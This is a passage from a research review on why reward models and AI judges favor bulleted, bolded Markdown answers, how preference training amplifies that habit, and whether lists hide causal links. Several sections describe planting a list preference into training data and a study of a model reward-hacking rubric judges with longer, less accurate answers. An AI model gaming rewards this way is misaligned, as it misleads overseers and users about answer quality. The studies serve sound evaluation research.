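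It is also somewhat unclear how the researchers made the less structured versions. The instruction printed for that step is identical to the one for reducing sycophancy. It asks the rewriter to remove language meant to be agreeable to the user and doesn't mention structure. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but readers still can't check what GPT-4o was told to do.

### Vagueness, where they don't

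For vagueness, the reward models disagreed with humans on more than half of the pairs of answers, which is no better than chance. They favored the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs. The AI judges differed most from people on vagueness and length.

Most of the questions came from a collection about natural language processing research. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose them because scientific questions need specific answers, so favoring a vague answer is clearly a fault. For the vague version, GPT-4o had to write an overview that sounded comprehensive by "briefly touching upon a wider range of related aspects". For the specific version, it had to go deeper into the most relevant aspect while keeping the answer about the same length.

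One question asked how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer explained in connected paragraphs what the work was for and how newer models had changed it. The vague answer listed eight labelled categories, including "Data Utilization", "Technological Approaches" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little more than a phrase for each. People preferred the specific answer, but the vague one scored higher.

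This result is closer to false decomposition than the result on structure is. False decomposition means presenting the parts of a problem as separate when they depend on one another. A list can still mention how two causes combine, but an answer that gives each of eight topics a single phrase has no room to. For example, a vague answer about rents might mention demographics, regulation, finance, construction and changing lifestyles without explaining what would happen if the city lifted its cap on building.

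Still, vagueness and false decomposition are different faults. An answer could be specific, giving five causes of rising rents with an exact percentage for each, and still be wrong about how the causes combine. A specific answer written to these instructions might also explain the zoning code in depth and never mention the hiring boom. The test compares broad answers with deep ones, and doesn't compare answers that separate causes with answers that connect them.

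In the published example of the vagueness result, the vague answer was the one with labels, so structure could have helped it win. If many of the vague answers had labels, the vagueness itself may even have lowered their scores, since the reward models scored the structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs but the vague answer higher in only about 61%.

The other weakness is that three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the research questions needed expert knowledge. For the other four features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited participants online. The three researchers agreed with one another more than the participants did on any other feature, but they knew what the test was for. Members of the public might have agreed with the reward models more often.

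It is also unclear why the models prefer vague answers. The raters' choices in the training data are an obvious source of the preference for structure. But vagueness was related to raters' choices in much the same way in the training data as in the edited pairs, where people and models disagreed, so the reward models apparently didn't just copy their preference for vagueness from the labels.

None of the studies described here tested false decomposition directly, though such a test would be simple to design. Researchers could take the list of reasons for rising rents, add "the cap only matters when there is a boom" to one copy and an equally long sentence about a sixth cause to another, and compare their scores.

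### Lists and bold text in 2024 models

Bharadwaj and colleagues treated structure as a single feature, whereas Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested lists and bold text separately. They collected answers to Arena prompts from seven small open models. For each pattern, they kept answers that contained it and removed it to create 200 pairs. The table shows how often the version with the pattern won, counting a tie as half a win.

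| Model | Type | Bold wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | AI judge trained for the task | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| Pairwise-model | Compares two answers directly | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | Standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX retrained to remove other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| ArmoRM | Scores several qualities, then combines them | 98.0% | 50.5% |
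| Zephyr | Reward implied by a DPO-trained model | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Bold text usually had a larger effect than lists, although bold labels have even less to do with how an answer divides up a problem. ArmoRM was neutral about lists but almost always gave the bold version a higher score. So a strong preference for "structure" may in some cases be mostly a preference for bold text. These preferences are hard to control. When the developers of OffsetBias retrained FsfairX on data designed to remove several other biases, the model's preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

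Zhang and colleagues expected an unbiased model to score close to 50%. That standard assumes formatting has no value to readers, which they didn't test by asking people to compare these pairs. They also edited each answer only once, so unintended changes could have affected the results. This matters more for lists, which have to be rewritten as sentences, than for bold, which can be removed without changing a word. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them.

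### Newer judges and reward models

More recent tests suggest that AI judges still had this preference in 2025. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges answers to 50 questions, with each answer formatted both in Markdown and as plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel out any bias toward the first answer, and could declare a tie. The table gives the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. Soumik and a volunteer also compared 30 of the pairs without knowing in advance which side would be in Markdown, and the last column shows how often they and the judges chose the Markdown version.

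| Judge | Markdown minus prose, all pairs | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | not tested | 57% |

Soumik concludes that four of the five judges are biased, because they chose Markdown much more often than people did. This seems to conflict with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people choose the structured version about nine times in ten. Soumik's study had only two human raters, which is too few to settle this, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as by chance. The two studies may also have tested different edits. Bharadwaj and colleagues' "more structured" answers could have been better organized, whereas Soumik's pairs were meant to have the same content with and without Markdown. If so,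 people may care about organization but very little about Markdown itself, while most of the judges reward both.

Choosing the better-looking of two equally good answers does little harm. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether formatting can make a worse answer win. They started with pairs that people had already judged, made the formatting of the better answer plainer and made the worse one more attractive. They then calculated

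flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit / verdicts that were correct before it

The flip rate for four strong general-purpose models used as judges ranged from 12% for Kimi-K2 to 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 41%. The seven reward models ranged from 20% to 50%. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Bharadwaj and colleagues had also tested, changed 46.8% of its correct verdicts. Its successor, built on the same base model, changed only 20.4%. The two were almost equally accurate before the edits, at 81% and 82%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. Zhou and colleagues credit the improvement to larger and better-selected training data.

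These rates may be too low. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check that the edits had not changed which answer was better, and dropped the pairs where its choice no longer matched the human one. This left 304 of the 500 pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro favored Markdown more strongly than any other judge in Soumik's test, so formatting may also have swayed it in some of the dropped pairs. That would leave mainly pairs with a wide gap in quality.

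Results from real votes are less encouraging about newer reward models. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 1,000 Arena pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. Five reward models usually scored the rejected answer higher, agreeing with the voters only 20% to 51% of the time. A small model from the newer Skywork series agreed 23% of the time. The test is deliberately hard, since it includes only votes against the usual pattern, and some of those votes were probably careless. It also mixes length with formatting, so it can't show how much each contributed.

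All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the judges that developers use in late 2026.

### Whether the question suited a list

A preference for lists is a fault only when a list doesn't suit the question. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested structure only on single-sentence questions in English, with no earlier conversation. A list suits their example, "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", because a reader can understand each benefit without the others. When they labelled the training data, they recorded whether each question called for a list, but they did not do this for the edited pairs, so their 89.5% combines questions that suit a list with any that don't.

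In Soumik's results, the judges' preference for Markdown varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown for every mathematics question, in both orders of presentation. On factual questions, the lead for Markdown ranged from 0.40 for GPT-4o to 1.00 for Claude. For creative writing, Gemini's lead for Markdown fell to 0.25 and Claude's to zero, while GPT-4o favored prose by 0.45. The judges therefore respond to the kind of text a question calls for, and Soumik acknowledges that on technical subjects they may be rewarding a real gain in readability.

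Each of these figures rests on only ten questions. The topics are grouped by whether they call for stories or technical answers, not by whether a problem's parts interact. Questions about rising rents and the benefits of exercise would both count as factual. A judge that favored lists equally for both would be rewarding the format whether or not the parts were separate.

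## How training turns a preference into a habit

When a reward model scores lists slightly higher than prose, training can make the policy write lists far more often than raters chose them. In the clearest before-and-after counts, preference training raised the share of a model's answers containing lists from about a quarter to roughly half. The model already wrote some lists before that training, so raters' tastes are only one source of the habit.

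### How a small bonus grows

With a drift penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β). If every list earns the same bonus over prose, then

new odds of a list = old odds of a list × e^(bonus/β)

where the odds are the chance of a list divided by the chance of prose. The table shows what the 0.64 bonus from a 65.5% preference does to a model that starts out writing lists in 30% of its answers. The last column uses a much weaker preference of 50.8%, roughly what LMSYS's regression implies for lists between answers of equal length.

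| β | Share of lists if raters choose them 65.5% of the time | Share of lists if raters choose them 50.8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 37% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so even a weak preference can become a habit if the penalty is small enough. These values of β are ordinary. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

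The calculation assumes that a list gets the same bonus whatever the question, and that lists and prose are otherwise equally good. The second assumption matters most when β is small, because training then magnifies differences in content too. If the best prose answer to a question scores one point higher than the best list on everything except format, a bonus of 0.64 is too small to make up the difference, and the ideal policy converges to prose as β shrinks.

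The 30% is also an average over many questions, while the formula applies to each question separately. If the starting model always writes a list for three questions in ten and never does for the other seven, no bonus will change how often it writes lists. At β = 0.1, if a question gets a list once in a thousand answers, that rate would rise to about 38%, but a rate of once in 100,000 would rise to only 0.6%.

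For most questions, a finished model either nearly always writes a list or almost never does. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers per question from each of 18 models. Among pairs of answers by one model to the same question, only 7% had a list in one answer but not the other, compared with 37% of pairs drawn at random across questions and models. Training may be part of the reason, since a small β pushes answers to each question toward whichever format scores higher on it.

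Real training also falls well short of the ideal, partly because the policy learns only from answers that people or models have written. In Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. If none of the five was a list, the policy learned nothing about lists from that prompt. Developers also stop after a limited number of passes through the data, long before the policy reaches the optimum.

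Some pipelines have no drift penalty. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the last training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models, rewards answers that a program can check and omits the penalty. Without it, the formula sets no limit on drift, so how much the formatting changes depends on how long training lasts and on whether correct answers happen to contain more lists.

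### Planting a preference for lists

Zhang and colleagues added a preference for lists to training data and traced its effect through the reward model to the policy. They started with 71,600 GPT-4-labelled preference pairs from UltraFeedback and removed the examples that contained lists. When a reward model trained on the remaining pairs compared versions of the same answer with and without a list, it scored the list version higher 51% of the time, which is close to neutral. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

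When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs, the reward model preferred lists 77.5% of the time. Most of the change came from the first 100 or so pairs, which were enough to reach 71.5%. Doubling the share to 1.4% added only two percentage points. Bold text needed more examples. The preference for it rose from 57.5% to 61% when the pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 88% when they made up 0.7%.

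So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in the list, so nothing else can account for the label. The filtering had also removed any pairs that might have trained the reward model to favor answers without lists. Ordinary preference data is less one-sided. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample, raters chose the less structured answer about a third of the time. But ordinary data also contains far more than 500 pairs that differ in structure.

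One weakness is that Zhang and colleagues made the test pairs the same way as the planted ones, so the reward model may have learned to recognize traces of the rewriting as well as lists. But the policies it trained did write more lists, which it would not have rewarded if it had learned only those traces.

The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 8B that had received only instruction tuning, using a reward model with both planted preferences. They compared three methods. Offline DPO collects answers from the starting model once and trains on them. Iterative DPO runs three rounds, each using new answers from the latest version of the model. PPO also scores new answers throughout training. The table includes two models that other teams trained from the same starting point, using larger preference datasets with no planted pairs.

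| Model | Answers with lists | Answers with bold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0% | 0.4% |
| Offline DPO, planted preferences | 44.8% | 4.2% |
| PPO, planted preferences | 46.9% | 22.7% |
| Iterative DPO, planted preferences | 55.6% | 26.9% |
| Iterative DPO, another team's ordinary data | 48.7% | 41.5% |
| PPO, another team's ordinary data | 57.4% | 7.9% |

In the last two rows, which matter most for real chatbots, ordinary preference data raised the use of lists about as much as deliberately biased data did.

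The increases are far below the theoretical limit. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of a list by 2.2 and iterative DPO by 3.4, whereas the ideal policy would multiply them by about 600 for a bonus of 0.64 at β = 0.1. Bold changed the most, although it is the weakest evidence of how an answer divides a problem. Its odds rose about 12-fold under offline DPO and nearly 100-fold under iterative DPO.

Online methods, which keep scoring new answers during training, had the largest effects. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO with 60,000. Each new round starts from answers that contain more lists and bold than the last, so the reward model has more formatted answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues also reset the reference point for the drift penalty at every round. In the ideal case, each reset multiplies the odds again, so three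 rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033.

Iterative DPO also raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a popular benchmark, from 10.2% to 33.1%. The benchmark corrects for length, but its judge is a GPT-4 model, and GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored lists and bold in Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs. Some of that gain may therefore come from formatting. A developer watching only the benchmark would see steady improvement.

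### How lists spread without being rewarded

In another experiment, the researchers trained the official chat version of Llama 3 8B with the nearly neutral reward model, which had no planted pairs. Lists and bold still became more common. The same happened without any training when the reward model was used only to pick the best of several answers. With both preferences planted, the share of lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4% as the number of candidates grew, and it also rose with the nearly neutral reward model.

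A reward model can do this if the answers it likes for other reasons tend to contain lists. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call the effect "trait hitchhiking" and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. That equation relates the change in a trait's average to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. For a small change in the share of lists, p, this gives approximately

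change in p = p × (1 − p) × (average reward of lists − average reward of prose) / β

With p at 30%, a gap of 0.64 and β at 1, the share rises to about 43%, close to the exact answer of 45%. The gap in this formula includes the effect of other traits that tend to accompany lists, such as greater length or more detail. An edited pair removes those differences, so a reward model can score both versions equally and still make lists more common in training. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates of this kind closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

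Models' habit of writing lists may not come from raters' taste for them. If better answers usually had lists, a model could learn to write lists from raters who cared only about quality. It would then also use them on questions where a list adds nothing.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that training amplifies existing tendencies. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made small, gradual changes, concentrated in formatting features in the network's later layers. Directly adjusting those features reproduced around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Formatting here could include how a model sets out its final answer to a mathematics problem, so the result isn't specifically about bullet points.

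### What models learn before preference training

Much of the text that models learn from is already in Markdown. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) points out that GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit all use it, and that widely used training collections draw on such sites. Nobody has published a precise estimate of Markdown's share of training text. Developers who select well-organized text for training may unintentionally select more Markdown.

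Freeburg compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that made it a chatbot, asking each version for ten essays. The base model produced 28 Markdown features, such as headings and bullets, in about 8,200 words, while the chat version produced five in about 9,200. So for this model, the later training as a whole reduced formatting.

The result shows that a model can pick up Markdown from its training text, but it is weak evidence about chatbots in general. Essays are normally written in paragraphs, so the chat version may simply have followed essay conventions better. The numbers are also unstable. In Freeburg's main experiment, the same chat model produced 1.9 features per 1,000 words, more than three times its rate in this comparison.

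Differences between chatbots suggest that later training has a large influence. When asked for essays with no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), GPT-4.1 used 6.3 Markdown features per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 1.0, and GPT-5.4 used none. All of these models presumably learned from large amounts of Markdown, so exposure alone can't explain the differences. But the developers' methods differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

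Models probably also learn to format by imitating formatted examples. The starting model in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment had been through instruction tuning but not preference training, and it already wrote lists in 27% of its answers, so its lists came partly from imitation. It almost never used bold, which appeared later in training.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in newer open models by comparing Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at each stage of training. They took out explicit requests for a format, such as "write in bullet points", and kept 263 open-ended prompts. Many of the formatting differences between the two models became pronounced during instruction tuning. By the end of training, the models differed more than they had after instruction tuning in whether they used headings, but less in how densely they used lists.

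This supports the idea that formatting habits form early, but it doesn't settle how much preference training adds. For lists, Qiu and colleagues measured how different the answers were, and two models can become more alike because both use more lists or because both use fewer. They also compared five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 and found that differences between families in whether an answer used a list shrank by 40%, but that result has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues' counts remain the clearest before-and-after evidence, but they come from one 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024.

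A base model's rate is hard to define because it depends on the prompt. Qiu and colleagues had to show their base models three sample answers before each question, using formatted answers in one version and unformatted answers in another. They treated the base models' results as a reference point and made their main comparisons between the later stages of training.

Nor is instruction tuning fully separate from preference training, since preference-trained chatbots write many of its examples.

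System prompts, chat interfaces and users' requests also affect how often lists appear. When Freeburg told twelve models to write in flowing paragraphs without Markdown, eleven stopped using it entirely, and the twelfth, Claude Haiku 3.5, used only about one Markdown feature per 1,000 words. A developer can change a product's formatting with one sentence in the system prompt, though the content may still be divided in the same way without the bullets. Chat websites display Markdown as clean headings and bold text, which is a reason to use it. Some requests are naturally answered with a list even though they don't ask for one, such as "Give me creative nicknames", one of Qiu and colleagues' prompts.

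None of these explanations is enough by itself. Models use Markdown even without a system prompt or an explicit request, so instructions can't fully explain it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the share of lists roughly doubled after preference training, although the training text and the instruction examples were the same before and after.

### Rewards that count items

Newer training methods may encourage itemized answers more directly. When an AI judge grades answers against a rubric or checklist, the policy earns credit for each criterion it meets:

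reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

This reward is additive, like a list of causes with no interaction terms. Suppose a rubric for the question about rents has five equally weighted criteria, one for each cause. An answer that names all five scores 5 out of 5, even if it treats them as separate. An answer that explains how the hiring boom and the cap on building together produced most of the rise, but leaves out the other three causes, scores 2 out of 5. If a sixth criterion required the answer to say that the cap matters only during a boom, the plain list would still score 5 out of 6.

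*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) justifies such checklists by arguing that many tasks have "an approximately decomposable reward structure". Its example is a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A judge can check each requirement separately, and an answer that meets two of the three earns two-thirds of the reward.

Checklist rewards have an advantage over a single yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer, which can have a variance as high as 0.25. Averaging five separate verdicts reduces that to at most 0.05 if the judge's errors are independent. Checklist rewards also raised accuracy by up to 11.1 points in tests on instructions that a program could check.

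Dash and colleagues also analyze a drawback of the checklist. It averages the results for the separate items, so an incomplete answer still gets credit, whereas a strict standard multiplies them, so one failure makes the total zero. Partial credit is a reasonable approximation for three formatting instructions, but a poor one when the missing item is the relationship that explains all the others.

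*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 rubric criteria for 500 medical prompts. It found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something in the answer, and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms" made up 17.9% of the weight.

Rubrics can also reward connections. The largest group of criteria, with 49.4% of the weight, required specific statements. One required the answer to say that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy and so dilutes the blood, which relates two quantities. But AI judges don't apply such criteria reliably. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases where the judge used in training gave credit but three stronger models all did not. In 33% of them, the answer had met only one part of a multi-part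 criterion. In another 17%, it made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rubrics nearly tripled the length of its medical answers, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's on 78%. The judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

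The researchers suggest that heavy formatting could help a model meet style criteria, but they give no figures for lists. Their other results don't indicate that formatting was the main source of the gain. The share of style criteria the model met rose by only six percentage points, compared with 18 for criteria asking for several items and 35 for safety disclaimers.

Two later papers try to separate the effect of length from the effect of how rubrics add up credit. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares a standard reward for coverage with one that also penalizes unnecessary content. On medical questions, adding the penalty made answers less than half as long, but they still covered nearly as many of the required points. One model trained only for coverage would finish an answer and then keep adding others.

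*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the decline in quality to adding up the rubric scores. Training with an additive rubric reward lowered a score for how appropriate the answers were, and making the answers 42% shorter did not restore it. Instruction tuning on example answers from the same collection raised the score from 54.1 to 66.3, whereas a reweighted version of the additive reward left it at 25.3. A drift penalty with β = 0.04 restored the score, but only by keeping the model close to where it started. This penalty is less loose than the earlier table suggests, because rubric rewards usually range only from 0 to 1.

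These results make it plausible that rubric training produces more itemized answers, but they don't establish it. Nobody appears to have published counts of lists before and after training with a rubric reward. Such a comparison would need to control for answer length, since longer answers have more room for both lists and explanations.

Some benchmarks reward formatting openly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MDEval*, treat "Markdown awareness" as a skill that makes chatbots easier to read. Their test asks GPT-4o to rewrite a model's answer so that it is "more structured", extracts the formatting from both versions, and calculates

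score = 1 − (edits needed to turn one version's formatting into the other's / length of the longer version)

An answer scores close to 1 if GPT-4o can add little structure to it. The researchers chose questions they thought deserved a well-formatted answer, and the scores agreed with human preferences 84% of the time. After further training on the benchmark's dataset, weaker open models scored about as well as GPT-4o. This training measurably increased their formatting, though it used examples rather than a reward.

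## What a list can and cannot say

A bulleted answer can explain how its items affect one another if they are full sentences. Short phrases usually leave out those connections, and a list of them may even include a cause that the full explanation ruled out. Experiments also show that requiring a particular format can change a model's answers, but the effects vary widely between models, and few of the experiments involve anything like a chatbot's bullet points.

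### The case against bullet points

*Strategic Stories* (Shaw, Brown and Bromiley, 1998) criticized the bulleted business plans at the manufacturer 3M, where Shaw oversaw strategic planning. It argued that a list can convey only three relations between its items, and only one at a time: their sequence, their order of priority, or simply that they belong together.

One of their examples is a plan to increase market share by 25%, profits by 30% and new products to ten a year. Better marketing might raise market share and so profits, which would pay for new products. New products might instead raise both market share and profits. Or windfall profits might pay for the advertising and new products that win market share. The plan fits all three accounts, but they call for different decisions. For example, cutting the budget for new products would undermine the other two goals in the second account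 but neither of them in the first.

The evidence for this argument is Shaw's experience of reviewing hundreds of plans, not an experiment. The article compares three bullets with a narrative of several hundred words about competitors, costs and deadlines, so the narrative contains much more information as well as connecting it better. The article also says that the managers behind one vague plan could probably have supplied the missing detail if asked. If so, the bullets hid some of the managers' thinking rather than preventing it.

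### The Columbia slides

The best-known example comes from the space shuttle *Columbia*. In January 2003, foam insulation struck its left wing shortly after launch, and Boeing engineers assessed the damage in a set of slides. The shuttle later broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003), Tufte analyzed one of the slides, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The slide had 11 short sentences at six levels of hierarchy. The fact that the foam was an estimated 640 times larger than the pieces in the test data appeared only in the last line.

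That line weakens the reassuring title, but nothing on the slide connects the two. A sentence could have connected them: "The model overestimated damage in tests, but the tests used far smaller pieces, so we can learn little from them about this strike."

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board included Tufte's analysis in its report and agreed that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that lives were at risk. It warned that condensing an analysis onto a slide loses information, and that an item's position can misrepresent its importance. The board called NASA's reliance on slides "an illustration of the problematic methods of technical communication", but it didn't blame the accident on bullet points, and PowerPoint doesn't appear in that chapter's findings or recommendations.

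Much of what went wrong had little to do with format. Managers refused the engineers' request for images of the wing. A manager left out the uncertainties in the analysis when summarizing it aloud for the team in charge of the mission. Engineers wrote hundreds of emails about the possible danger, 90% of them in ordinary paragraphs by Tufte's count, but concerns that engineers at two NASA centers raised by email never reached that team.

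Tufte later wrote in *PowerPoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports* that CAIB and a second review board had both concluded that PowerPoint was inappropriate for engineering reports. CAIB's wording in this chapter is weaker. It fits better with the argument of a critic in Design Observer (2003) that PowerPoint was probably not a major contributor to the accident.

CAIB also described a clearer case of false decomposition that didn't involve slides. By 2001, the shuttle program no longer required Boeing to analyze hazards for the shuttle as a whole, so Boeing analyzed each subsystem separately. The board found that this approach could not identify harmful interactions between systems. NASA's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards, and rewriting it in paragraphs would not have supplied the missing analysis.

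### One explanation written three ways

Linguists call the links between statements discourse relations. They include cause, condition, contrast and concession, which accepts a point but limits its importance. This short explanation of rising rents has five connecting words, each marking a relation:

> Rents rose because employers hired thousands of newcomers. Builders would have kept up if the zoning code had let them. The code had barely affected rents in earlier years, whereas now it turned a small rise into a steep one. Interest rates climbed, although only after most of the rise in rents.

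A typical short list under the heading "Why rents rose" might be:

- New jobs
- Zoning limits
- Higher interest rates

A more careful list under the same heading could be:

- Employers hired thousands of newcomers, which pushed rents up.
- The zoning code stopped builders from keeping up, as they otherwise would have. It had barely affected rents in earlier years, but now it turned a small rise into a steep one.
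- Interest rates explain little, because they climbed only after most of the rise.

| Relation in the paragraph | Connecting word | Short list | Careful list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: hiring raised rents | because | Kept, by the heading | Kept |
| Condition: builders' response depended on the code | if | Lost | Kept |
| Contrast: the code matters now but didn't before | whereas | Lost | Kept |
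| Concession: interest rates rose but explain little | although | Reversed | Kept |
| Sequence: interest rates rose after most of the rise in rents | after | Lost | Kept |

The short list keeps one of the five relations. It also introduces an error, because its heading labels every item a cause, including interest rates, which the paragraph discounted as a cause. Readers can't tell whether the bullets are ordered by date, by importance, or arbitrarily.

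The main problem is the cut from 50 words to seven. The careful list has 54 words and keeps everything, and a seven-word sentence, "Jobs, zoning and interest rates raised rents", has the same faults as the short list. Bullets make this kind of cut easier because they don't need a verb or a "because". The careful list also loses some of the convenience of a list, since its second item makes little sense without the first and an editor can't freely delete or reorder items.

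### What lists do well

Many answers, such as a recipe or the benefits of exercise, have few relations between their parts that a list would leave out. Sub-items can show which parts belong to which whole.

Tables can show interactions more precisely than sentences. The earlier table of rents with and without a hiring boom and a cap on building shows how large the interaction is, whereas the paragraph above shows only that there is one. Tufte's alternatives to bullets include full sentences, tables, equations and sketches of causal models. He advised NASA's risk analysts to replace their slides with one large table ranking the risks, with a column for comments.

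Prose can also hide a missing connection that would be easier to see in a list. "Employers hired thousands of newcomers. Moreover, the zoning code limited building. Meanwhile, interest rates climbed." This reads smoothly but relates the three causes no better than the short list does. Shaw and colleagues warned against this kind of story, made of bullets joined by "and then". Using a phrase such as "which in turn" can be worse, because the writer is then claiming a causal link they may never have checked.

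### Experiments that change the format

A model might work out how causes interact but leave the interactions out of its list. Or writing the list might keep the model from working them out, because each word it writes affects the words that follow. Researchers have looked for such effects by asking models to answer in a set format, usually JSON, which puts information into labelled fields that software can read.

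*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that such restrictions significantly reduced models' reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally did more harm. Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, a company that makes tools for structured output, and blamed the study's prompts and the way the researchers extracted the answers. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Long, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that performance varied significantly across 15 formats, including lists. But *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found no causal effect on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios.

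Differences between the models tested explain part of the disagreement. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic. Merely asking for JSON lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models by about five points on average, and asking for Markdown lowered it by about three. Three of the four closed models, all fairly recent, showed little or no loss. The Markdown request required only a heading for the reasoning and another for the answer, so it didn't make the model split up the problem.

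The loss seems to come partly from changes in length. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed most, in either direction. Letting models reason before they formatted the answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. It helped less with writing, which is closer to what chatbots do with open questions. Asking for LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered five models' writing scores by about 5 to 16 points, and reasoning first did not close the gap.

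The logic puzzles come closest to problems with interacting parts, since each clue limits what the others allow. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model, began with a Markdown table when it could choose its own format, and it filled in the table before working through the clues, so early mistakes spread. JSON with a field for reasoning improved its accuracy by about eight points. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points from every structured format, apparently because the template helped it keep track of the clues. Structure can therefore help with interacting parts when it leaves space for reasoning, though it can hurt if the model commits to an answer too early.

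More demanding formats can do more damage. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), models had to fill in JSON fields for their understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, the checked steps and the answer. On hard mathematics problems, this reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 89% to 53%. Its accuracy was 81% when the prompt asked for the same content in prose, so the extra instructions explain only a small part of the loss. Much of the rest came from answers that ran out of space. But GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when it had plenty of room, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96% to 91% on harder competition problems, or by only seven answers out of 133.

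Accuracy in mathematics is weak evidence of which causes a model would mention in an explanation. Parikh (2026) used questions with many valid answers, such as "Name a tree", in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*. Asking for JSON pushed models toward the most common choices. For "Pick a word", the most popular answer rose from 41% of responses to 64%. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a color in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. YAML and CSV, two other data formats, had no reliable effect on the full set of questions, and putting the answer in square brackets made answers more varied. A format might similarly push a model toward the standard causes of rising rents, but one-word answers can't show whether it does.

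A format that requires a model to state how things are related can improve its causal reasoning. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) tested models that first wrote out a kind of causal graph. The graph shows which variables are directly linked and, where the evidence settles it, which one affects the other. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the F1 score, which balances missed conclusions against false ones, from 77 to 86. A version that used prose scored 68, but it also took an extra turn, so the prose may not be why it scored lower.

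Layout may matter much less when the words already state the relations. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) gave two OpenAI models the same statements, either as labelled instructions or as connected prose, and asked for equations. The labels did not reliably make the two models' equations behave more alike, even in tests where the effect of one input depended on another. One measure in those tests did improve, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the method of analysis. The experiment did not vary the layout of the models' own writing or test whether their equations were correct.

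### Telling an omission from an error

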